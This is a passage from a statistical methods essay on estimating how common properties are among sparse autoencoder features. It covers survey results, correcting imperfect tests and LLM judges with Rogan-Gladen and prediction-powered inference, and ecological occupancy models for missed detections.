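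$$r = \frac{9/17}{8/124} \approx 8.2$$

A filter based on whether a feature fires mostly on one amino acid kept 25 features, of which 14 (56 per cent) passed, giving a ratio of about 9.3. Jedryszek and Crook thought of this second filter after looking at this panel, so its ratio may be lower elsewhere. Still, a single sensible filter can evidently raise the share that passes from a small minority to a majority.

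### Features that never reach the test

A feature's strongest examples may share an obvious theme even if the feature misses many similar passages. For instance, a feature for harmful requests might activate on only some of them. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define feature sensitivity as the chance that a feature activates on text similar to its activating examples.

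They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write similar ones, without describing the feature. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of ten new texts that activate it. Leaving out the description avoids a common ambiguity. If a feature fails to activate on text written from a description, either the feature or the description could be at fault.

Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about 1 million for Gemma 2 2B, but tested only 2,061 of them. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens. They also excluded features that failed to activate on more than a tenth of their own examples after those were cut to short snippets. Without this second filter, a feature that needs a long context could have looked insensitive only because the new texts were short.

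Of the 2,061 features, 1,347 had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Among these, 82 (6.1 per cent, interval 4.9 to 7.5) activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (1.7 per cent, interval 1.1 to 2.5) activated on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that "many interpretable features have poor sensitivity". This is reasonable as a statement about absolute numbers, but about 94 per cent of the interpretable features they tested activated on more than half of the new texts, which was their cut-off.

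These narrow intervals describe only features that survived the exclusions. The share of all 10,000 sampled features that are both interpretable and insensitive in this sense would be 0.8 per cent if none of the 7,939 excluded features qualify, and 80 per cent if all of them do. The true figure is surely nowhere near 80 per cent, but the survey doesn't provide a better upper limit. The excluded features are also unlikely to resemble the tested ones, since they are rarer or depend more on context.

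The exclusions also complicate comparisons between dictionaries. Tian and colleagues found that average feature sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of 1 million. The share of features they excluded rose from 51 to 79 per cent over the same range, so they were comparing about half of each small dictionary with about a fifth of each large one. The decline remained when they changed the exclusion cut-off and when they adjusted for activation frequency. It therefore seems real for the kinds of feature they could test.

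This survey has the best human check of the group. Blinded annotators, including at least one of the authors, rated 62 generated texts on which an interpretable feature had failed to activate. They considered 79 per cent of these texts indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 per cent for a set of actual activating examples. Poorly written text therefore explains few of the failures, though it may explain some of the most extreme ones. Eight interpretable features did not activate on any of the new texts, and Tian and colleagues note that three of them may have failed because the texts began immediately with the words meant to activate the feature.

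### Full counts

For some properties, researchers have checked every feature. Bricken and colleagues' count of 168 dead features gives an exact share of 4.1 per cent for their dictionary and their 100 million examples. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda measured how each feature's direction is spread over the neurons of another one-layer model. A single neuron was enough to describe 4 per cent of the directions well, two to ten neurons were enough for another 4 per cent, and the remaining 92 per cent were spread over many neurons. Nanda found no dead features, but more than half of the features were active less than once in 10,000 tokens.

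Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) counted a rarer property in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Some directions in a model's activation space have little direct effect on which token it predicts next. For every feature in one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they calculated the fraction of its encoder direction that lies in the ten directions with the least effect. This fraction was 0.2 or higher for 0.4 per cent of features.

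These features made up 0.4 per cent of the dictionary, and three-quarters of them were dense, meaning that they were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. That three-quarters made up 40 per cent of all the dense features, so dense features are about $0.4 \times 0.75 / 0.40 = 0.75$ per cent of the dictionary. Their share would be much larger if features were weighted by how often they fire.

The 0.4 per cent is exact, but it is not the share of features that do a particular job. Sun and colleagues suspected that the model uses features in these directions to regulate how uncertain its predictions are. Ablating some of the most strongly aligned features changed the uncertainty much more than ablating random features did, but ablating others had almost no effect.

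*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) uses automated interpretation to describe and score every feature in two dictionaries of 32,768 features each. It uses 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, which makes about 13 million judgements in total. The aim was to compare features that recur across training runs with those that don't, and the recurring ones scored higher on average.

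The Boltz-1 study has both a full count and a sample. Of the layer's 743 alive features that fire on at least 20 amino acids in the data, 98 (13.2 per cent) fire mostly on a single type of amino acid. In the low-frequency sample, 25 of 136 (18.4 per cent) do. The sample's interval, 12.8 to 25.7 per cent, only just includes the full-count figure of 13.2. The gap could be due to chance, or these features could be more common in the low-frequency band.

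### The results side by side

| Source | Population | Features tested | Property | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, passage-level | All 65,536 coordinates | 1,000 | Responds to a high-level concept | 34.8% (31.9 to 37.8) |
| Wang and colleagues, token-level | All 65,536 coordinates | 1,000 | Responds to a high-level concept | 17.2% (15.0 to 19.7) |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed encoder | Alive features | 200 | Automated score above 0.7 | About 30% (24 to 37) |
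| Jedryszek and Crook, strict pass mark | Low-frequency band, after screening | 141 | Intruder found in at least half of trials | 12.1% (7.7 to 18.5) |
| Jedryszek and Crook, lenient pass mark | Low-frequency band, after screening | 141 | Intruder found more often than by guessing | 43.3% (35.4 to 51.5) |
| Tian and colleagues | Features that survived exclusions and scored at least 0.9 | 1,347 | Activates on half or fewer of similar texts | 6.1% (4.9 to 7.5) |
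| Sun and colleagues | One full dictionary | All | Aligned with directions of little direct effect | 0.4% (full count) |

These shares can't be ranked, because almost every row has a different property and population. The only direct comparisons are between Wang and colleagues' two dictionaries, which went through the same test, and between the two pass marks for Boltz-1.

None of the three sampled surveys by Wang, Jedryszek and Tian and their co-authors reports both how often its test passes features that lack the property and how often it fails features that have it. Jedryszek and Crook's known features and Tian and colleagues' human ratings each provide part of this information. The three surveys also don't report a second result for their sampled features on new examples, which would show how many features had failed only because of the examples used the first time. The Boltz-1 study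 comes closest because it runs many trials per feature, but its published result combines them into one accuracy.

All three surveys also weight every feature equally, so they don't show how much of a model's activity the features with the property account for. None of the shares they report measures features' effects on the model's output. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features from each dictionary, but they reported an average score, not the share of features that had an effect. Arad and colleagues' output scores for random features are more informative about these effects.

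## Correcting for a test that makes mistakes

If a test flags 12 per cent of sampled features, that figure includes some features that lack the property and omits some that have it. Neither random sampling nor testing every feature removes these errors. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect blood test. Their standard correction uses the test's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

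Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that the test flags a feature that has the property. Specificity (Sp) is the chance that it clears a feature that lacks it, so the false-alarm rate is $1-\text{Sp}$. If a share $\pi$ of features have the property, the test correctly flags a share $\text{Se}\,\pi$ of the population and wrongly flags a share $(1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi)$. On average, the naive prevalence $p$, which is the share flagged, is therefore

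$$p = \text{Se}\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\pi) = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,\pi + (1-\text{Sp})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\hat\pi_{RG} = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which calls the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of prevalence. The corrected estimate is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by Youden's $J$. $J$ is the rate at which the test flags features with the property minus the rate at which it flags features without it. The correction appears to have no published use on model features.

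### Why false alarms matter most

Suppose that a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 12 per cent of features. The true share depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 / 0.79 | 13.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 / 0.75 | 9.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.70 | 2.9% |
| 0.88 | 0 / 0.68 | 0% |
| 0.85 | −0.03 / 0.65 | −4.6% |

A test with a specificity of 0.88 would flag 12 per cent of features even if none of them had the property. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less here. If a test with a specificity of 0.95 flags 12 per cent of features, raising the assumed sensitivity from 0.6 to 1 only lowers the estimate from 12.7 to 7.4 per cent.

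False alarms dominate when a property is rare because nearly every feature lacks it and could be wrongly flagged. If 20 of 1,000 features have the property, a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 finds 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. The naive prevalence estimate is then 6.5 per cent, more than three times the true 2 per cent. Even very good tests have this problem. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a test with 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, which flags 1.9 per cent of people when 1 per cent have the disease.

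The naive figure can also be too low. For the test that is right 80 per cent of the time on features with the property and 95 per cent of the time on the rest, false alarms and misses cancel out when 20 per cent of features have the property. The naive figure is too high when the true share is smaller than that and too low when it is larger.

A common complaint about the method is that it can give negative estimates, as in the last row of the table. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) raises this complaint and also objects that the method treats the error rates as known. But a negative estimate can be informative. Apart from chance, the flagged share can't be lower than the false-alarm rate, so a clearly negative estimate means that the assumed specificity is wrong for this population. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*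 (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to rule out such combinations of error rates.

The formula can't correct for a test that finds nothing, because with $p = 0$ the corrected estimate is zero or less for any test that is better than chance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

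### Uncertain error rates widen the interval

Researchers usually estimate sensitivity from $m_1$ features known to have the property, and specificity from $m_0$ features known to lack it. If they test $n$ features in the survey itself, the standard error of the corrected estimate is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}$$

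Suppose the survey flags 120 of 1,000 features, and the test correctly classifies 95 of 100 known negatives and 80 of 100 known positives. The corrected estimate is 9.3 per cent, with a standard error of 3.0 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 15 per cent. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval would be about 7 to 12 per cent. About three-quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity and less than 3 per cent from uncertainty in the sensitivity. Testing more known negatives would therefore narrow the interval much more than surveying more features would.

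Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of validation cases, which works best for fairly accurate tests:

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{Sp}}{1-\text{Se}}}$$

For the 200 cases in this example, the rule gives a split of about 157 negatives and 43 positives, which lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 2.6 points.

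A survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, shows how uncertain a prevalence estimate can be when the test has been checked on few known negatives. Of 3,330 volunteers, 50 tested positive, or 1.5 per cent. In the validation data first available, the test wrongly flagged 3 of 371 people known to lack antibodies, a false-alarm rate of about 0.8 per cent. The corrected prevalence estimate is also about 0.8 per cent, but all but one of the 95 per cent intervals that Cai and colleagues calculated from these data included zero. A false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent would explain every positive result, and 3 errors in 371 is consistent with that rate. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) analyses the same survey with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent and still finds a second peak at zero in the distribution of plausible prevalences.

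In a starker example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, and the correction reduces this to 2.4 per cent. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

The usual confidence interval is unreliable near zero, as it is for uncorrected shares. Cai and colleagues instead build an interval from every prevalence that a simulation-based test fails to reject. Lee and colleagues use a simpler adjustment that adds imaginary successes and failures to each count. In simulations, their intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time, whereas intervals around the uncorrected share almost never did.

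### Where the error rates come from

The most reliable way to estimate the test's error rates is to take a random subsample of the surveyed features and judge them again by a better method. For example, a person might read a hundred passages to check a test based on ten, or the researcher might run real ablations to check a gradient-based estimate of an effect. Because the subsample is random, the error rates apply to the population in the survey.

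Checking only the flagged features is not enough to correct for the test's errors, because it gives only the positive predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the chance that a case is real if the test is positive. This value changes with prevalence even when the test stays the same. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, it is 80 per cent if 20 per cent of features have the property, but only 25 per cent if 2 per cent do. Checking only flagged features also doesn't show how many features with the property the test missed.

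If the property is rare, a random subsample will contain few features that have it, so researchers can add planted positives, which are features they already know to have the property. Jedryszek and Crook used 20 amino-acid features this way, which exposed a faulty output limit. But known cases tend to be the clearest ones, so they make the test look more sensitive than it is on ordinary features, and the corrected prevalence comes out too low.

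A researcher can measure the test's specificity on controls known to lack the property. If the property is that a feature responds to a single concept, the researcher could mix passages from several unrelated features and present them to the judge as if they came from one. If the property is that a feature's effect depends on its direction, random directions are a natural control, as in Li's comparison across seeds. These controls can also be too easy to reject. A judge that rejects a random mix of passages might still accept a feature that responds to two related concepts, so the specificity measured on random mixes would be too high.

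Error rates measured in one population may also not hold in another. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues used the same correction, which machine-learning researchers call adjusted classify-and-count, to estimate what share of recorded crashes involved animals (*Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data*, 2026). On new records like those used for calibration, the average error was less than 0.1 percentage points. When they calibrated on three states and estimated the share in Iowa, they got between 1 and 3 per cent, but the true figure was 14 per cent.

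Language-model judges raise the same concern. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to decide whether two items from different peer reviews were similar. The judge was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The validation set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the paper calls its assumption that the rates apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

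Sharing error rates is especially risky when comparing two populations. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a $J$ of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. Using one model's error rates for both could produce a confident estimate that the worse model was better. The formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by $J$, which enlarges it, so with a weak test the corrected comparison can be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

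The judge's errors could distort Wang and colleagues' comparison of two dictionaries, in which 34.8 per cent of features in the passage-level dictionary and 17.2 per cent in the other passed as high-level. If the judge had a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent for both dictionaries, the corrected shares would be 31 and 9 per cent, a wider gap than the published one. But if the false-alarm rate were 30 per cent for the passage-level dictionary, its corrected share would be 8 per cent, and the ranking would reverse. There is no particular reason to think the false-alarm rates differ this much, but ruling it out would require a validation sample from each dictionary.

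### Prediction-powered inference

If the trusted labels come from a random subsample, there is a more direct correction. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is the difference estimator from the discussion of full counts, with equal inclusion probabilities. With test results $g_j$ and trusted labels $y_j$ for a subsample of $m$ features, it becomes

$$\hat\pi_{PPI} = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_j - y_j)$$

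PPI doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, because only the net error matters.

Suppose a language-model judge flags 12 per cent of 10,000 random features, and people carefully examine another 400 from the same dictionary and find the property in 38. The judge flags 30 of those 38 and wrongly flags 20 others, so its total of 50 is too high by 12 features, or 3 percentage points. The corrected estimate is $12 - 3 = 9$ per cent.

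A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance:

$$\hat\pi_{PPI++} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p - \bar{g})$$

$\bar{y}$ is the share of the 400 that the people flagged, and $\bar{g}$ is the share that the judge flagged. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value in this example is about 0.56.

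| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 trusted labels alone | 9.5% | 1.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.8% | 1.7 points |
| PPI | 9.0% | 1.4 points |
| PPI++ | 9.2% | 1.1 points |

With PPI++, the 400 trusted labels give an estimate about as precise as 675 would give alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one from the trusted labels alone, because it uses them only to measure the judge's error rates and doesn't use the fact that 38 of the 400 features have the property. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the trusted labels are a random subsample.

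Lee and colleagues show that, even if the judge can label unlimited cases, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than the trusted labels alone only when the judge is accurate enough. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when the true share is 50 per cent, about 0.93 when it is 10 per cent and about 0.98 when it is 2 per cent. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the condition.

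Rogan-Gladen is the right choice when the validation set is not a random subsample. The test above gets 95 of 100 negatives and 80 of 100 planted positives right. With 5 false positives and 20 misses, it underestimates the share of positives in the validation set by 7.5 percentage points. PPI would add those 7.5 points to the naive estimate of 12 per cent and give 19.5 per cent, because it assumes that half of all features have the property, as in the validation set. Rogan-Gladen uses the two error rates separately and gives 9.3 per cent. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations where the true share differed between the survey and the validation set but the judge's error rates did not.

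### Evidence that feature tests raise false alarms

No published study appears to give both error rates for a test of SAE features, but several experiments suggest that false alarms are common for some properties. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and scored their descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. The trained and random versions of the largest model had similar scores, while in the smallest models the trained versions scored higher. A control that replaced each token's input with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the test could at least detect features with no consistent pattern.

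The effect on a prevalence estimate depends on the property. If the property is having a description that predicts the feature's activations, features from the random models may really have it, because most responded to only one token or a few. Their high scores would then not be false alarms. If the property is reflecting something the model learned, no feature of a fully random model has it, and every pass is a false alarm. A high average score is then weak evidence that a trained model's features have the property. They may still have it, and features at later layers did respond to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but not in the random ones. Heap and colleagues also compare scores rather than the share of features above a pass mark, so their results don't provide a specificity for the formula.

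*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomises the SAE and leaves the language model intact. In its most successful control, each decoder direction starts at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by at most about 37 degrees. These partly frozen SAEs had an average interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The score measures how accurately a language model sorts 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages, so guessing would give about 0.5.

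A random direction in a space of 2,304 dimensions has almost no chance of starting within 37 degrees of any particular underlying feature. The high scores therefore show that a feature can be easy to describe even if its direction is unlikely to match one that the model uses. They don't show that the descriptions are wrong, because training still adjusts when each feature activates. Tests of effects are not immune either. Partly frozen SAEs scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. (The paper's synthetic experiments, in which most SAEs recovered under a tenth of the underlying features, concern missing features and not false alarms.)

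The fixed-encoder control is more useful for a prevalence estimate because it gives the share of features that pass, about 30 per cent at a threshold of 0.7. Suppose the property is having a clear activation pattern that training produced, the test's sensitivity is 0.9, and 45 per cent of features in a trained dictionary score above 0.7. With 30 per cent as the false-alarm rate, the corrected share is $(0.45 - 0.30)/(0.90 - 0.30)$, or 25 per cent. The interval for the control's share is 24 to 37 per cent, which gives a corrected share between 15 and 32 per cent. This range assumes that features lacking the property in the trained dictionary pass as often as features in the control, which nobody has checked.

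van der Ben and colleagues studied whether scores repeat, which is a separate question from whether they are right. They measured the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences between features and not the choice of passages, corpus or describing model. When they redrew the passages, this share was 0.18 for detection scores on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. For simulation scores it was about zero. Average scores changed much less. Across four corpora, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688.

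Noise can distort the estimated share of features above a threshold even when it leaves the average score unchanged. Suppose that features' true scores have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 is added to each. Differences between true scores then account for a fifth of the variance in measured scores, close to the detection result for Pythia. If both distributions are normal, only 0.1 per cent of features have a true score above 0.8, but 9 per cent will have a measured score above it. Averaging ten independent draws per feature would reduce the measured share to about 0.6 per cent.

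The study does not show that any particular published share is too high. With a pass mark below the average score, the same noise would make the share too low. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Error rates depend on the whole procedure, including the corpus, the number of passages and both language models, so a validation sample scored with a different procedure may give the wrong correction.

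### Properties with no gold standard

All of these corrections compare the test with a more accurate measurement. If the property is that ablating a feature changes the output by at least a given amount, a larger set of ablations is sufficient. If the property is that a feature responds to a single concept, there is arguably no gold standard, because careful people may disagree about whether "hospitals and clinics" is one concept or two.

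One reply is to define the property by a procedure, such as the majority view of three trained annotators who read 100 passages. Lee and colleagues similarly treat human judgement as the truth and assume that a protocol set in advance resolves disagreements. The share of features with the property is then well defined, though readers may doubt that it measures what they care about.

We can also correct the estimate using bounds on the error rates. Suppose the test flags 12 per cent of features, and everyone accepts that its sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.9 and its specificity between 0.92 and 0.98. The corrected share is lowest when sensitivity is highest and specificity lowest, which gives $0.04/0.82$, or 4.9 per cent. It is highest in the opposite case, at $0.10/0.58$, or 17.2 per cent. A range of 5 to 17 per cent, plus sampling error, is wide but still rules out many claims. *Robust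 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a related approach for language-model judges, based on constrained maximum likelihood.

Several imperfect tests can also take the place of one perfect test. *Posterior-based proposals for speeding up Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) explains that, without a gold standard, estimating both prevalence and the error rates requires at least two independent results for each individual. A single test is not enough because it yields only one number, the share flagged, for three unknowns (the prevalence, the sensitivity and the specificity). Two different tests yield three numbers (the shares flagged by both, by only the first and by only the second) for five unknowns. Three tests yield seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is usually enough. Two tests are also usually enough if they are applied to two dictionaries with different prevalences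 and each test's error rates are the same in both. Ecologists similarly repeat a single test to estimate how often they miss an animal that is present.

The calculation assumes that the tests err independently given the feature's true status. Three language models that read the same ten passages probably won't err independently. If they all made the same mistakes, they would agree perfectly, and the calculation would estimate their error rates as zero. Giving each judge different passages removes one shared source of error, and replacing one of the models with a human annotator removes another. The tests must still measure the same property, because combining an activation score with an ablation result would estimate the prevalence of whatever the two have in common.

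## Estimating missed cases from repeated tests: the occupancy model

Hearing a toad at a pond shows that toads live there, but hearing nothing is much weaker evidence that they don't, because they may just be quiet that evening. The share of ponds with a recorded toad is therefore usually lower than the share with toads. Ecologists correct for this by visiting the same ponds several times and fitting an occupancy model, which estimates how often a visit misses toads that are present. They can do this without already knowing whether toads live at any of the ponds. A test for a property of a feature can miss the property in a similar way, for example if ablating the feature changes the output only on certain prompts and the test includes none of them.

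### Toads and spring peepers in Maryland

*Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) introduced the standard occupancy model and applied it to records from 32 wetlands in Maryland. Volunteers visited after sunset, listened for three minutes and noted which frogs and toads they heard. For each species, MacKenzie and colleagues kept only the dates between its first and last recorded call, so that it could be heard throughout the period. Nobody had visited three of the wetlands in that period, which left 29.

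| Species | Visits per wetland | Wetlands where heard | Observed share | Estimated share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American toad | 8.9 on average (2 to 58) | 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Spring peeper | 9.6 on average (2 to 66) | 24 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

The estimate for toads is 44 per cent above their observed share, while the estimate for spring peepers, a small, noisy frog, is barely above theirs. The paper doesn't give a detection probability per visit, but dividing the observed share by the estimated share gives the proportion of wetlands estimated to have the species where volunteers recorded it over the whole series of visits. That proportion is about 70 per cent for toads and about 97 per cent for spring peepers.

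The correction for toads is quite uncertain. With a standard error of 0.13, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.74, which includes the observed share of 0.34. The volunteers also chose the wetlands themselves, and an occupancy model can't correct for a biased choice of sites, so the estimate describes these 29 sites and not Maryland's wetlands in general. MacKenzie and Royle (2005), in *Designing occupancy studies*, call generalising from such a sample a "leap of faith".

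### The probability of a detection history

Let $\psi$ be the probability that the species is present at a site, and let $d$ be the detection probability, the chance that one visit finds the species if it is present. Each site has a detection history with a 1 for each visit that found the species and a 0 for each visit that did not.

Take a site with the history 0110. The species must be present, which has probability $\psi$. The first visit missed it, the next two found it and the last missed it again, so

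$$\Pr(0110) = \psi\,(1-d)\,d\,d\,(1-d)$$

A site with the history 0000 is different because there are two ways to get it. Either the species is present and all four visits missed it, or it is absent:

$$\Pr(0000) = \psi\,(1-d)^4 + (1-\psi)$$

If $\psi$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.4, the two terms are 0.039 and 0.7, so about 5 per cent of the sites with no detections would have the species.

If nobody made one of the visits, its factor drops out of the product. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, losing 10 per cent of visits at random raised the standard error by only about 5 per cent.

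Multiplying the probabilities for all the sites gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole dataset for given values of $\psi$ and $d$. Suppose there are $n$ sites with $K$ visits each, that $n_+$ sites have at least one detection, and that there are $D$ detections in total. Then

$$L(\psi, d) = \psi^{n_+}\, d^{D}\,(1-d)^{K n_+ - D}\,\left[\psi(1-d)^K + 1-\psi\right]^{n-n_+}$$

The estimates are the values of $\psi$ and $d$ that make this as large as possible. If $d$ is the same for every site and visit, they satisfy two simple equations. Writing $d^* = 1-(1-d)^K$ for the chance that at least one of the $K$ visits finds a species that is present,

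$$\frac{D}{n_+} = \frac{K d}{d^*} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat\psi = \frac{n_+/n}{d^*}$$

The equation on the left uses only sites where the species was found. These sites will average close to one detection each if the species is hard to find and nearly one per visit if it is easy to find, so the average determines $d$. The equation on the right divides the observed share by $d^*$ and caps the result at 1. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a test with perfect specificity and a sensitivity of $d^*$, except that the sensitivity is estimated from the repeated visits instead of from known positives.

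A single visit to each site lets us estimate only the product $\psi d$, not $\psi$ and $d$ separately. If one visit finds the species at 12 per cent of sites, it could be present at 12 per cent and always detected, at 30 per cent with a detection probability of 0.4, or at 60 per cent with a detection probability of 0.2.

### From ponds to features

Researchers have used occupancy models outside ecology. *A cross-sectional investigation of Leptospira at the wildlife-livestock interface in New Zealand* treats each mouse as a site that a bacterium may occupy, and three laboratory tests as visits to that site. A mouse that tested positive on the first two tests and negative on the third has the history 110. In *Occupancy modeling and resampling overcomes low test sensitivity*, Sanderlin, Golding and colleagues (2021) simulated the same approach for people and the virus that causes COVID-19.

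The translation to features is just as direct.

| Ecology | Disease | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Person or animal | Feature |
| Species | Virus or bacterium | Mechanistic property |
| Visit | One diagnostic test | One independent test battery |
| Site is occupied | Person is infected | Feature has the property |
| Detection probability | Test sensitivity | Chance that one battery flags a feature that has the property |
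| Share of sites occupied | Prevalence | Prevalence |

No published work appears to have applied the occupancy model to SAE features. Ecologists have borrowed from machine learning, however. *StatEcoNet* (Seo, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2021) puts neural networks inside an occupancy model to study where bird species live.

Sanderlin and colleagues compared a rapid test that detects 30 per cent of infections with a slower one that detects 78 per cent, in a simulated county of 25,000 people. When 1,250 people (5 per cent) took five tests each, the two tests gave about equally accurate estimates of prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1 per cent, however, the typical error with either test was at least as large as the prevalence itself. A sample of that size will contain only one or two infections at that prevalence, and testing the same people again cannot add more. A survey of features for a very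 rare property would have the same problem, so it would need more features or a good screen.

### What the model assumes

The basic model assumes that each feature either has the property or lacks it throughout the survey. This assumption is easier to meet for features than for toads, because the language model and the dictionary stay the same between batteries. But the property must be defined over a fixed body of text, for example as "ablation has a clear effect on at least 1 per cent of the passages in this corpus where the feature is active". If it were defined by the effect on the 50 passages in a particular battery, a feature could have the property in one battery and lack it in the next.

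The batteries must also be independent, meaning that if a feature has the property, missing it on one battery doesn't change the chance of missing it on another. Running the same 50 passages four times would give identical results, so the model would make no correction for missed features, however many there were. Each battery should therefore use separately drawn passages, preferably from different documents.

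MacKenzie and Royle recommend rotating observers among sites, because if the same observer always surveys the same sites, differences between observers will look like differences between sites. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't test half the features only on code and the other half only on news. Testing every feature on the same four batteries avoids this, and the model can give each battery its own detection probability if one is harder than the others.

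The occupancy model also assumes that the test gives no false positives, since one detection is enough to count a feature as having the property. This favours a strict test, even though it will miss more real effects, because the model can estimate how many were missed but cannot remove false detections. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies features linked to a chatbot's personas, accepts a steering effect only if it appears both at temperature 0, where text generation has no randomness, and at temperature 1.

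Finally, $d$ must be the same for all features that have the property, or the model must include whatever makes it differ. According to *presence doc*, the US Geological Survey's guide to occupancy software, unexplained variation in detection makes the estimate of occupancy too low. Variation in $\psi$ is believed to be less harmful, because the estimate is then an average, provided that detection is not directly related to the chance of presence. The likelihood also treats the features as independent, so if the sample contains many near-duplicates that pass or fail together, the standard error will be too small.

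### Properties that suit the model

The occupancy model best suits properties that show up only on some prompts but are unmistakable when they do. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) provides an example from GPT-2. In each prompt, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The study ablated the ten features most selective for a particular name. This reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average when the answer was the name the feature was selective for, and had essentially no effect on other prompts.

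Suppose the property is "ablation clearly lowers the score gap on some prompts in this task", and one prompt with the right name is enough to show it. If the answers are drawn at random from 100 names, a battery of 50 prompts will include any given name with probability $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 0.40. A single battery would therefore miss about 60 per cent of the features with the property. Four independent batteries would include the name at least once with probability 0.87.

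Effects also vary between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved the average result in the intended direction, but moved between 29 and 43 per cent of test cases in the opposite direction, depending on how the vector was made. The paper tested steering vectors computed from example prompts, not SAE features, but its results still suggest that one small battery may be a poor guide to what an intervention does on other prompts.

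The occupancy model is unsuitable for some properties that vary between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a component's importance as an average over all relevant inputs, which researchers estimate from a limited sample. If the property is that this average exceeds a threshold, chance can push a battery's result above the threshold as well as below it. A detection then doesn't prove that the component has the property, and it would be better to pool all the batteries into one larger measurement.

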